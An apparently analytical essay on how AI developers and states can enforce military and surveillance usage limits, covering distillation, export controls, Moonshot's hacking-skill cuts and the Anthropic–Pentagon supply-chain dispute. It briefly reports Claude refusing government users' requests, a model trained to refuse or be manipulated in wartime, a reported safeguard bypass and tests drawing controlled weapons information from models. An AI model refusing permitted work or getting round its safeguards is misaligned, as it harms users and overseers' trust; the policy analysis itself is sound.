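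Military researchers in China have used the same method. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents and found that researchers had trained domestic defence systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026). The resulting models are small and specialised and can run locally without vast computing resources. A developer's ban on military use would not prevent this even if the researchers obeyed it while collecting the answers, because they can ask ordinary questions about programming or reasoning, and the military use begins later, in a different model.

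Unlike theft, imitation requires sending prompts through the developer's own systems, which can help the developer detect it. The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and sharing information among developers and cloud companies to recognise campaigns spread across several of them. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected imitators so that those answers are less useful for training. This is risky because a hospital or software company could be wrongly suspected and receive worse answers without knowing it.

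Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argued in *Mind the Gap* that attacks through ordinary access already made discussions about publishing weights "futile". They wrote that an adversary can use a model's answers to reconstruct its behaviour or extract some of its training data, even if the developer never publishes the weights.

Later evidence suggests that this goes too far. The British and American government institutes that test AI models tried Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model never took full control by running code of its choice, whereas the most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, it did not acquire the best models' hacking ability that way. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails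 frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may itself explain the gap. Training on a model's answers captures only part of what stealing its weights would, so a developer that keeps its weights secret still protects the rest.

### What limits can travel with the file?

A licence is the simplest limit to attach. It can forbid certain uses or require large companies to ask permission. Meta's did both, requiring permission for services with more than 700 million users. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes the licence Moonshot chose for Kimi K3 as restrictive. Such terms conflict with the standard definition of open-source software, which, as Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes, forbids discrimination against "fields of endeavor". The risk of a lawsuit and a lost customer may deter a bank or a defence contractor from breaching a licence,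 but it would do little to deter a foreign army.

Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests. Copies of the weights keep these refusals, but anyone who holds a copy can train it further to remove them. Forkast writes that safeguards can be removed quickly from open-weight models. Kimi K3 had little to remove. The British and American testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations.

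A stronger method is to keep the model from learning the skill. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company had seen its model's hacking ability rise during training, although it had not tried to teach hacking. It traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

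It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. In the test, each model received a program's source code, a compiled copy and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model had three attempts to exploit the flaw and run code of its choice. The released model solved 81 percent of the tasks, and the version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent.

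The cuts doubled the share of hacking tasks that Kimi K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the released model still solved about four out of five. Kimi K3 had solved a third (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so three months of progress added far more hacking ability than the cuts removed. Much of that ability apparently comes from knowing how to program, which Moonshot wanted the model to keep.

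Moonshot's stated aim was only that its open weights not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports, and it judged that closed models remained ahead. By that standard the release may be reasonable, since attackers with access to the best closed models already had a better tool. But closed models come with monitoring, which K3.1 Pro lacks. A state with its own collection of exploits could also train the missing material back into K3.1 Pro.

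Removing skills from a model would not enforce most military usage limits, because "mass surveillance" and "lethal autonomous warfare" describe purposes, and the skills behind them are ordinary. An analyst who compiles files on citizens needs a model that can match names, summarise conversations and draw up lists. An insurance office needs the same abilities, so a developer can't remove them without ruining the product.

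Khlaaf and colleagues propose removing personal data from training sets, because commercial models might otherwise help armies and their adversaries find and track people. This would reduce the personal information in a model before anyone prompts it, but it would do little against an intelligence service that supplies telephone records itself.

Fingerprinting aims to show where a model came from. A developer might train a model to give a particular odd answer to a secret prompt, or record statistical patterns in its weights that survive some further training. If a suspect model gives the same answer, the developer has evidence that it was derived from the developer's model. Giving each customer a slightly different version could also show whose copy leaked. The fingerprint would then serve as something like a serial number, which would be useful in a lawsuit or a dispute between governments.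 But just as investigators must find a missile before they can read its serial number, a developer must be able to prompt the suspect model or inspect its weights to test for a fingerprint, and it can do neither if the model is on an isolated army network. A determined holder may also be able to weaken the fingerprint with more training.

### Hardware still behaves like an exported good

A copied model file is useless without computers to run it, and computers are much more like missiles than the file is. A factory makes a known number of chips, and a buyer who gives one away has one fewer.

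Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights would fill ten of them, and answering prompts takes more memory. In practice, an operator would want two servers of eight chips each, staff to maintain them and a reliable power supply. An army could easily buy all this, but a militia would struggle to.

Large-scale use of a copied model needs more hardware. Unit 8200 reportedly wanted to store a million calls an hour. Suppose it also wanted a model to read every transcript. If each transcript were 1,000 tokens long and an eight-chip server could read 10,000 tokens per second (these figures are invented), keeping up would take about 28 servers, or 224 chips.

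- Tokens to read: 1,000,000 × 1,000 = 1 billion per hour, or about 278,000 per second
- Servers needed: 278,000 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 28
- Chips needed: 28 × 8 = 224

Chip controls could therefore limit mass surveillance more easily than they could limit a single analyst's query, though a wealthy state could still afford 224 chips. A smaller model would need fewer, and China's military researchers have been training small models of this kind.

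Hardware purchases also leave records. The House committees cited procurement documents in which the Chinese military sought servers capable of running DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. Those documents would not have recorded a download of the model files.

Wasil and colleagues describe several ways to find hardware that a government has not declared. Investigators could estimate a site's computing from its electricity use, inspect data centres to establish their size, or rely on chips that report their own location. Each method has gaps. Energy estimates may catch only large violations, and a state could hide a data centre's consumption by placing it inside a power plant. Two servers in an army basement would probably escape every method except location reports. The methods are better suited to finding secret training projects, which need thousands of chips, than to finding secret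 use of a model.

Export controls have had some effect on the supply of new models. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told Fortune (2026) that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on research and efficiency. It still produced one of the strongest open-weight models. Constantin reports that the White House has accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If that is true, Moonshot's success is partly explained by diversion, a problem arms inspectors would recognise.

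Even perfect chip controls would limit only who can use a model and how much, and would leave the purpose open.

### How fast a copy ages

A copied model improves only if its holder improves it, while its developer keeps training better ones. How much this matters depends on how quickly someone else publishes an equally good replacement.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay using an index that scores old and new models on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he found the first public closed model that scored at least as high and counted the days between them. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Several earlier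 open-weight flagships had been two to six months behind when they came out. Mozilla's September figures are similar, with an average gap of about four months.

These are averages across many skills, and the gap can be wider in some of them, as Kimi K3's hacking results showed. Raschka also notes that the developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A government that gets early access to those models could be further ahead than the public scores show.

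A developer's refusal delays a customer by roughly the gap between closed and open models. A customer that loses access to the best closed model can expect to download one of similar general ability in about three months, without monitoring or a way for the developer to cut off access. American agencies may have to wait longer if they avoid Chinese models. The chairmen of the two House committees want to bar such models from federal contract work. That would leave Ergo, which is about six months behind, as the best open alternative.

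A delay of a few months can matter a lot when both sides are improving. An army that attacks computer networks with a model a few months old may face defenders who have used a newer one to repair the flaws. The delay matters much less in the telephone-records example, because the people in the records aren't defending themselves with a newer model. A copied model that can already sort calls by who spoke to whom will still be able to do so in five years.

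## What can an exporting state do to enforce its terms that a company cannot?

A developer has no power over a stranger who runs a copy of its model, but a state may be able to prosecute that person. In the arms trade, the state sets the conditions, and the manufacturer must obey them too. An AI developer, by contrast, writes its own usage policy, judges whether a customer has broken it and decides how to respond. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the resulting standards for access as fragmented, with AI companies making ad hoc decisions about different customers.

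### Law, embassies and penalties

A usage policy binds only the customer that accepted it, whereas export law applies to everyone within the state's jurisdiction, whatever they have signed.

American law gives the state wide powers over exports. The research centre CSET describes the "catch-all" controls of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports of civilian technology with military uses. An exporter needs a licence for any American item, however ordinary, if it knows that the item will help someone make or use missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It counts as knowing if it sees a high probability of such use or deliberately avoids finding out. The bureau can also tell a company that a particular sale needs a licence. Other controls forbid Americans to support these weapons programmes anywhere, even with foreign or open-source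 technology. In December 2022, Congress let the bureau extend these controls to cover support for foreign military, security and intelligence services.

The 2022 power could matter for copied models. The US government could forbid American engineers and companies to install, adapt or maintain a model that a foreign intelligence service has downloaded, even though it can't stop the service from running the model. A developer can give such orders only to its own staff.

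States can also inspect more easily because they have embassies and, under programmes such as Golden Sentry, the buyer's consent. Their intelligence services can compare the buyer's account with satellite images or intercepted messages, whereas Microsoft learned from the Guardian what Unit 8200 was storing. This advantage is smaller for software. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies the arms trade, points out that export authorities see much less of a software transfer than of a shipment, and need specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. States also don't always investigate the evidence they have. The US government had its own indications that the coalition in Yemen might have misused American weapons, and investigated none of them.

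States and AI developers differ most in the penalties they can impose. A developer can withhold its own product, while a state can order every company in its jurisdiction to stop supplying the offender and can retaliate in unrelated areas. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule on AI chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American export system. The bureau may also ban exports to the companies involved.

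A state can usually withstand the dispute that follows when it enforces its terms, because it can later offer the buyer loans, intelligence and defence guarantees. But having so much else at stake also gives it reasons not to enforce them. In September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to affiliates of certain blacklisted companies. It suspended the rule in November, during a trade truce with China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 2027. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that the bureau had added nobody to its blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. At the time, the bureau was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

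A company has no alliances to protect, so Microsoft could cut off part of Unit 8200's service within weeks without considering how Israel might respond on intelligence sharing or at the United Nations. The Internet Governance Project, a group that studies internet policy, argues that companies also know their systems in more detail than governments do and often react to risks sooner. That is plausible for faults in a model, such as a way to get round its refusals, but less so for misuse by a security agency, because a developer can know how a model works without knowing whether an analyst has legal authority for a search.

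### When one supplier refuses

A company that turns down a government's terms may lose the sale to a competitor within hours, as Anthropic did when OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon. The Internet Governance Project concludes that principled companies will need legal support for their limits to last, including laws protecting them from retaliation and imposing some consequence on companies that abandon their principles under pressure.

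Exporting states have the same problem and a partial remedy. The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) that each will control. They also tell one another about certain refusals. A member that approves a sale of dual-use goods that another member has refused in the past three years is supposed to report the approval within 60 days. European Union states go further with arms. They must consult the government that refused a sale before they approve an essentially identical one.

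These rules don't prevent undercutting, but they make a government explain itself to its partners. Their well-known weaknesses are that each Wassenaar member makes its own licensing decisions, that the group can change its lists only if every member, including Russia, agrees, and that China and Israel are not members.

States don't yet have much to coordinate on military AI. SIPRI notes that after many years of discussion, they still have not specified which military and security uses of AI are dangerous enough to warrant especially strict export controls. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires its members to consider the risk of grave human-rights violations before they approve an arms export, but licensing officers have no agreed answer on whether AI target selection is acceptable.

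AI developers could try to coordinate on their own. Suppose the largest ones agreed that no intelligence service may use their models to compile files on its own citizens without evidence against each person. They would need a shared definition, or customers would choose the developer with the loosest one. They would also have to know that none of them had signed a private exception, which is hard to check when governments black out their contracts or, as with Project Nimbus, keep the terms confidential. If one developer cut off a customer, the others would have to refuse the same project. The group would also need the developers of the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, because a rejected customer could otherwise download a model only about three months behind the best closed one.

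Competition law might prevent such a pact. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts have condemned some joint refusals to deal without asking whether they did harm. In 1983, about a hundred publicly paid lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, DC, refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that better pay would mean a better defence for their clients, but in 1990 the Supreme Court held that their boycott was illegal. In 1978, it had rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

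An agreement that covered only surveillance, not prices, would be easier to defend than the lawyers' boycott, since the developers would gain little financially. The engineers' case is more worrying for them, because it suggests that a court may refuse to accept safety as a reason to limit competition at all. Each developer could lawfully adopt the same term on its own, although any of them could then drop it. They could probably also share methods for auditing customers, as long as each decided for itself whom to serve. The safest course would be a government-sponsored agreement. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets the US President approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. But developers would then need the approval of a government that might be one of the customers they wanted to restrain.

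### Who may set limits on a state?

Smith's claim for companies was modest. He said that Microsoft is not a government and simply chooses what to sell. On this view, a company needs no public mandate to set a usage limit. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) notes that suppliers often bar the use of a technology in some countries or industries, or by children, and that a buyer who dislikes the terms can look elsewhere.

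Berger gives companies a larger role. He builds on the idea of "surveillance intermediaries", which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein developed in 2018 to describe technology companies that stand between a state and the data it wants. Apple acted as one when it refused to help the FBI unlock a gunman's iPhone after an attack in San Bernardino, California. Berger wants companies that supply the infrastructure to act as intermediaries too, because courts so often defer to security agencies.

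Courts may also have no grounds to object, because some surveillance that troubles developers is legal. The Internet Governance Project points out that US agencies can buy location data, browsing histories and financial records from commercial brokers, and that AI lets them combine these into detailed profiles of individuals. An agency could legally do this on a very large scale.

The Pentagon, by contrast, holds that private companies should not try to control how the military operates, according to The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). There is a serious democratic argument for this view. Voters can remove a government and legislators can cut its budget, but neither can dismiss the chief executive of an AI company. The question of company control seldom arose with earlier military technology because, as CEPA's *The Battle Over AI Warfare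 and Surveillance* explains, the Pentagon either built critical systems itself or closely controlled their production.

Shoker also weakens the companies' case, finding that their military policies are vague and change often, which leaves executives free to decide later what they will allow. The public also knows very little about the companies' contracts with defence and intelligence agencies. A limit does little to check a security agency if executives can rewrite it whenever a large contract comes along and outsiders can't read it.

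Berger accepts some of this. He asks how well placed technology companies are to judge such matters and wants them to publish clear policies. He also says they have a duty not to end programmes that are lawful and justified. He suggests that American lawmakers consider giving the federal government a say when a company cuts off a security agency, but warns that lawmakers might restrict companies too hastily.

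The democratic argument is strongest when the people affected can vote. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, whose calls Unit 8200 stored, have no vote in Israeli elections, so the Israeli government can't claim a mandate from them. The argument's strength also depends on how easily the customer can find another supplier. If a rival takes over within a day, the first developer's withdrawal hasn't stopped the state from doing anything. If every major developer kept to the same terms, their executives would decide what governments could do with AI. The argument would then be hard to answer, so a pact among developers would most need public approval if it worked.

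Chatham House regrets that contract negotiators, rather than legislatures or international bodies, are deciding whether AI may be used to kill without human oversight or to monitor a whole population. Nuclear technology, aviation and pathogen research all have binding, if imperfect, treaties. States are unlikely to agree on one for AI soon, but a single state could already make a usage limit a condition of an export licence. Its companies could not then undercut one another by offering looser limits, and a foreign customer that broke the terms would have to deal with a government.

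### Weights, access and answers

A state can enforce its terms through export law only if that law covers the model. According to SIPRI, control lists cover software specially designed or modified for a controlled item, and technical information required to achieve the item's controlled performance. A model trained to steer a particular missile would probably qualify, but a general-purpose model that can help with missiles among many other tasks mostly would not. The lists also generally exempt anything in the public domain, which helps open-weight models avoid control.

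In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the US export control list. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 chip rule formally removed the entry for weights.

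A customer with hosted access never receives the weights, and the bureau has long held that using software over a network is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three bureau opinions to this effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to extend the bureau's powers to remote access, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports. The bill mainly targets Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad, but IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* suggests that the bill could also affect how the bureau treats AI models.

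A model's answers may fall under export law even when access to the model does not. American rules on weapons information depend on what the information is for, so a radar design is just as restricted when a model produces it as when an engineer does. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on public models from four US developers. The testers asked plain questions without trying to trick the models, and every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of weapon. The testers did not build anything to check the information.

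Just Security argues that the developer is probably the exporter in such a case, because it decides who may use the model and what safeguards to install. Civil liability for export violations doesn't depend on intent, so a developer might be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering.

It is hard to see how a developer could comply. A licence for 500 machine guns names one buyer and one destination, and an official can study it for weeks before the guns ship, but a hosted model produces a new item with every answer. According to Just Security, classifying a piece of technical information can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location and on whether the information has already been published. At one hour each, reviewing the ten million yearly prompts of the hypothetical customer described earlier would take 5,000 full-time experts.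 Blocking every subject that might be controlled would also block much of the ordinary engineering, research and teaching that people use models for.

Licensing the customer's account would be more practical than ruling on every answer the model gives. Officials would approve an agency for a period and set conditions on its use of the model, much as they might for a long-term service contract. In June 2026, the Commerce Department tried to control accounts for the first time, though in a much cruder way.

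### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

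*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of the danger. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

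Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the bureau require a licence without first publishing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the bureau had often sent such letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers, but had never used one so broadly. Mayer Brown found two legal grounds in the letter, a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had previously supported a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world. A legal-technology company that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

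On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after what Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* describes as a national security review with the company.

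The state acted much faster here than in most arms cases, partly because it skipped the usual consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter beforehand and did not have to, S&P Global reported. He said the government makes its own assessments of the risks of advanced models. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that officials were increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies. A secret order with no stated reasons is little better than limits set on governments by executives who have no public mandate.

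The withdrawal left the legal question open. An executive order of 2 June asks developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the order is explicitly voluntary, although its procedures could become something companies feel obliged to follow. Kessler supported that view when he told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay away.

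### Controls on who, not what for

Even if the June controls had lasted, they would have done little to enforce a usage policy. Lutnick's second letter dealt with "diversion risks" and with which organisations could have the model. An approved intelligence service could have used Mythos 5 to sort its citizens' telephone records without a new licence. Export control of this kind checks that a model is with an approved recipient, much as Blue Lantern does for rifles.

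Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees policymakers beginning to regulate who may use a model and for what purpose, rather than the model itself. He warns that this would make companies gatekeepers who have to monitor users and judge their intentions. To do that, a developer would need access to the logs, which Anthropic does not have for Claude Gov. A licence could help by requiring the customer to keep logs and admit an independent auditor. A government could insist on this more easily than a company, because it could bar all its developers from selling to a customer that refused.

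States do sometimes make export controls depend on how equipment is used, and these controls can continue to apply after delivery. The November chip rule requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement also applies if a data centre begins to serve such customers after receiving the chips. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt because the bureau thinks they pose less of a threat.

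But the rule is about computing power that could help a rival's armed forces. Its threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips, while the hypothetical system that read a million call transcripts an hour needed only 224. A surveillance agency could stay far below the threshold, so it would never need to explain what it was doing.

SIPRI suggests that governments name the uses of AI that should trigger controls, such as fully autonomous weapons, and extend the rules on military customers to customers likely to commit grave abuses. The United States could also use its 2022 power over support for foreign security services to bar American companies from helping with a particular surveillance programme. Officials would have to be willing to use such powers against a partner, and the record of arms exports gives little reason to expect that. Even if they did, developers in other countries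 could still sell to the same customer.

The system would not cover the developer's own government. According to CSET, export controls do not apply to activities that take place entirely within the United States and involve no foreign person. If the analyst with the telephone records works for an American agency, nothing is exported, so there is no licence to revoke.

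## What happens when the customer is the developer's own government?

Blue Lantern and Golden Sentry check foreign recipients of US arms. When the US Army buys rifles from an American factory, no embassy team counts them and nobody signs an end-use certificate. The army answers to its commanders, military courts, inspectors general and Congress, and the factory has no part in that oversight. Arms monitoring therefore offers no precedent for a supplier that wants to hold its own government to usage terms.

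A home government has powers over the supplier that no foreign customer has. A foreign ministry that dislikes a developer's terms can argue or buy elsewhere. The US government can also regulate an American developer, order it to supply, and stop other companies from using its products. In the first half of 2026, it used or threatened to use each of these powers against Anthropic.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

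Until then Anthropic had been a trusted supplier. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy already contained the limits that later caused the dispute, and the Pentagon had not recorded them as a security risk.

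The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed offering Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic had different reasons for the two bans. On weapons, it said that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. A manufacturer is well placed to judge that, and the objection would weaken as models improved. On surveillance, Anthropic said that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, which is again a point about the product. But it also said that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to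 cover. The Pentagon had a fair reply to that, that Congress should decide whether the law needs changing.

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract through which the department buys AI services. The clause removes a developer's limits wherever they go further than the law. For example, if an agency had legally bought the telephone records of millions of Americans from a commercial broker, the clause would let its analyst search them with the model, while Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would probably forbid it. The clause would not permit the search if it was illegal.

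The customer also writes some of the rules that remain. The Pentagon's requirements for human control of weapons are largely its own policy, which it can change without asking Congress.

### From the ultimatum to the designations

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it.

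He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with it. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President require companies to prioritise national defence orders, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

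These threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the other that it is too important to do without. Hegseth never invoked the Act, so no court had to decide whether the Act can force a developer to supply a model on terms the developer has rejected, or to retrain a model that refuses certain tasks.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon wanted. He accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. He had repeatedly offered in private to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

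The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which on its face covered even uses of Claude unrelated to military work. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began to cut off access within days.

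The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the Pentagon relied on section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers defence purchases for national-security systems, and section 4713 of title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to be filed in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two places. It filed both cases on 9 March.

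| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | an "adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | similar acts, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Court | federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | set aside on 27 August 2026 | upheld on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

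### The Pentagon's case

A commander who plans an operation around a tool has to know that it will work. The Pentagon feared that a supplier with strong views about war might one day decide to block its use. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him on 4 December that the department would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of its red lines. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer with minutes to act can't wait for a company to answer, and the call would give an executive a say in a military decision.

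Press reports said that an Anthropic executive had raised concerns with a contractor, Palantir, about the use of Claude in the raid of 3 January that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic itself put these reports before the court, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Eric Hamilton, a government lawyer, said at a hearing that Anthropic might go beyond complaining and "manipulate the software", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

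The department can't rule this out by inspecting the model. An armourer can take a rifle apart, but nobody can yet read a model's weights and list everything it will refuse to do. Testers learn only how it responds to the prompts they try. A model trained to refuse in one rare wartime situation could pass thousands of tests and still refuse when that situation arose. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude had already refused government users' requests more than once, according to the summary of its opinion in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

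The Pentagon could also argue that ending its own contract with Anthropic was not enough. Other companies build Claude into products they sell to the military, so Anthropic could remain in the Pentagon's systems as a subcontractor.

The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The Pentagon's methods for preventing such a veto were unusual, but other large customers share its aim, as Israel's reported terms for Project Nimbus show.

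### Anthropic's answers

Anthropic replied that it could not do what the Pentagon feared. It said that it can't reach Claude Gov once the model is installed, and that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. The Pentagon also audited the Anthropic technology it already had, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit found any tampering. The best-documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came from the ordinary commercial model.

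Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in the operation abroad. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it or had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. A contractual ban differs from case-by-case approval because the customer knows about it in advance and can plan around it. The offer of exceptions by telephone blurred that difference, though the department would have had to call only if it wanted an exception.

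Anthropic's answer is convincing on remote control but weaker on future models, because the company decides how to train them and tests can miss problems. But that is true of every developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

The Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI makes the technical argument harder to believe. If the main danger were a supplier's ability to change how a system behaves, OpenAI, which can update its classifiers, would be a greater danger than Anthropic was with Claude Gov. The more important difference was that OpenAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes" as the terms of use.

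Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, points out that the Pentagon could also have ended its relationship with Anthropic more simply, through ordinary procurement, but chose a law that agencies rarely use.

### Judge Lin's ruling: punishment for speaking out

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Most importantly, she found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech.

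Under the legal test, the company must first show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. The government can then defend itself by proving that it would have acted the same way anyway. Lin had unusually direct evidence of motive. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "arrogance" in his announcement. According to Michael's assessment, the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without trouble, and the penalties came a day after Amodei's public statement.

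The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had kept quiet about its refusal. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the government's own lawyers had written that the department feared Anthropic would secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. If so, signing on 27 February would not have removed the risk, and the refusal to sign could not fully explain the designation.

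This is the most disputable part of her ruling. Hegseth had threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's statement, and had tied it to a contract term. Lin answered that the argument had already reached the newspapers before he made the threat. Timing alone can't show which prompted the designation, the refusal or the criticism, because Anthropic refused the term and criticised the government in the same statement. The breadth of the penalties is better evidence, because a department worried about sabotage of its weapons systems has no need to stop a housing agency from using Claude, or a defence contractor from using it for unrelated work.

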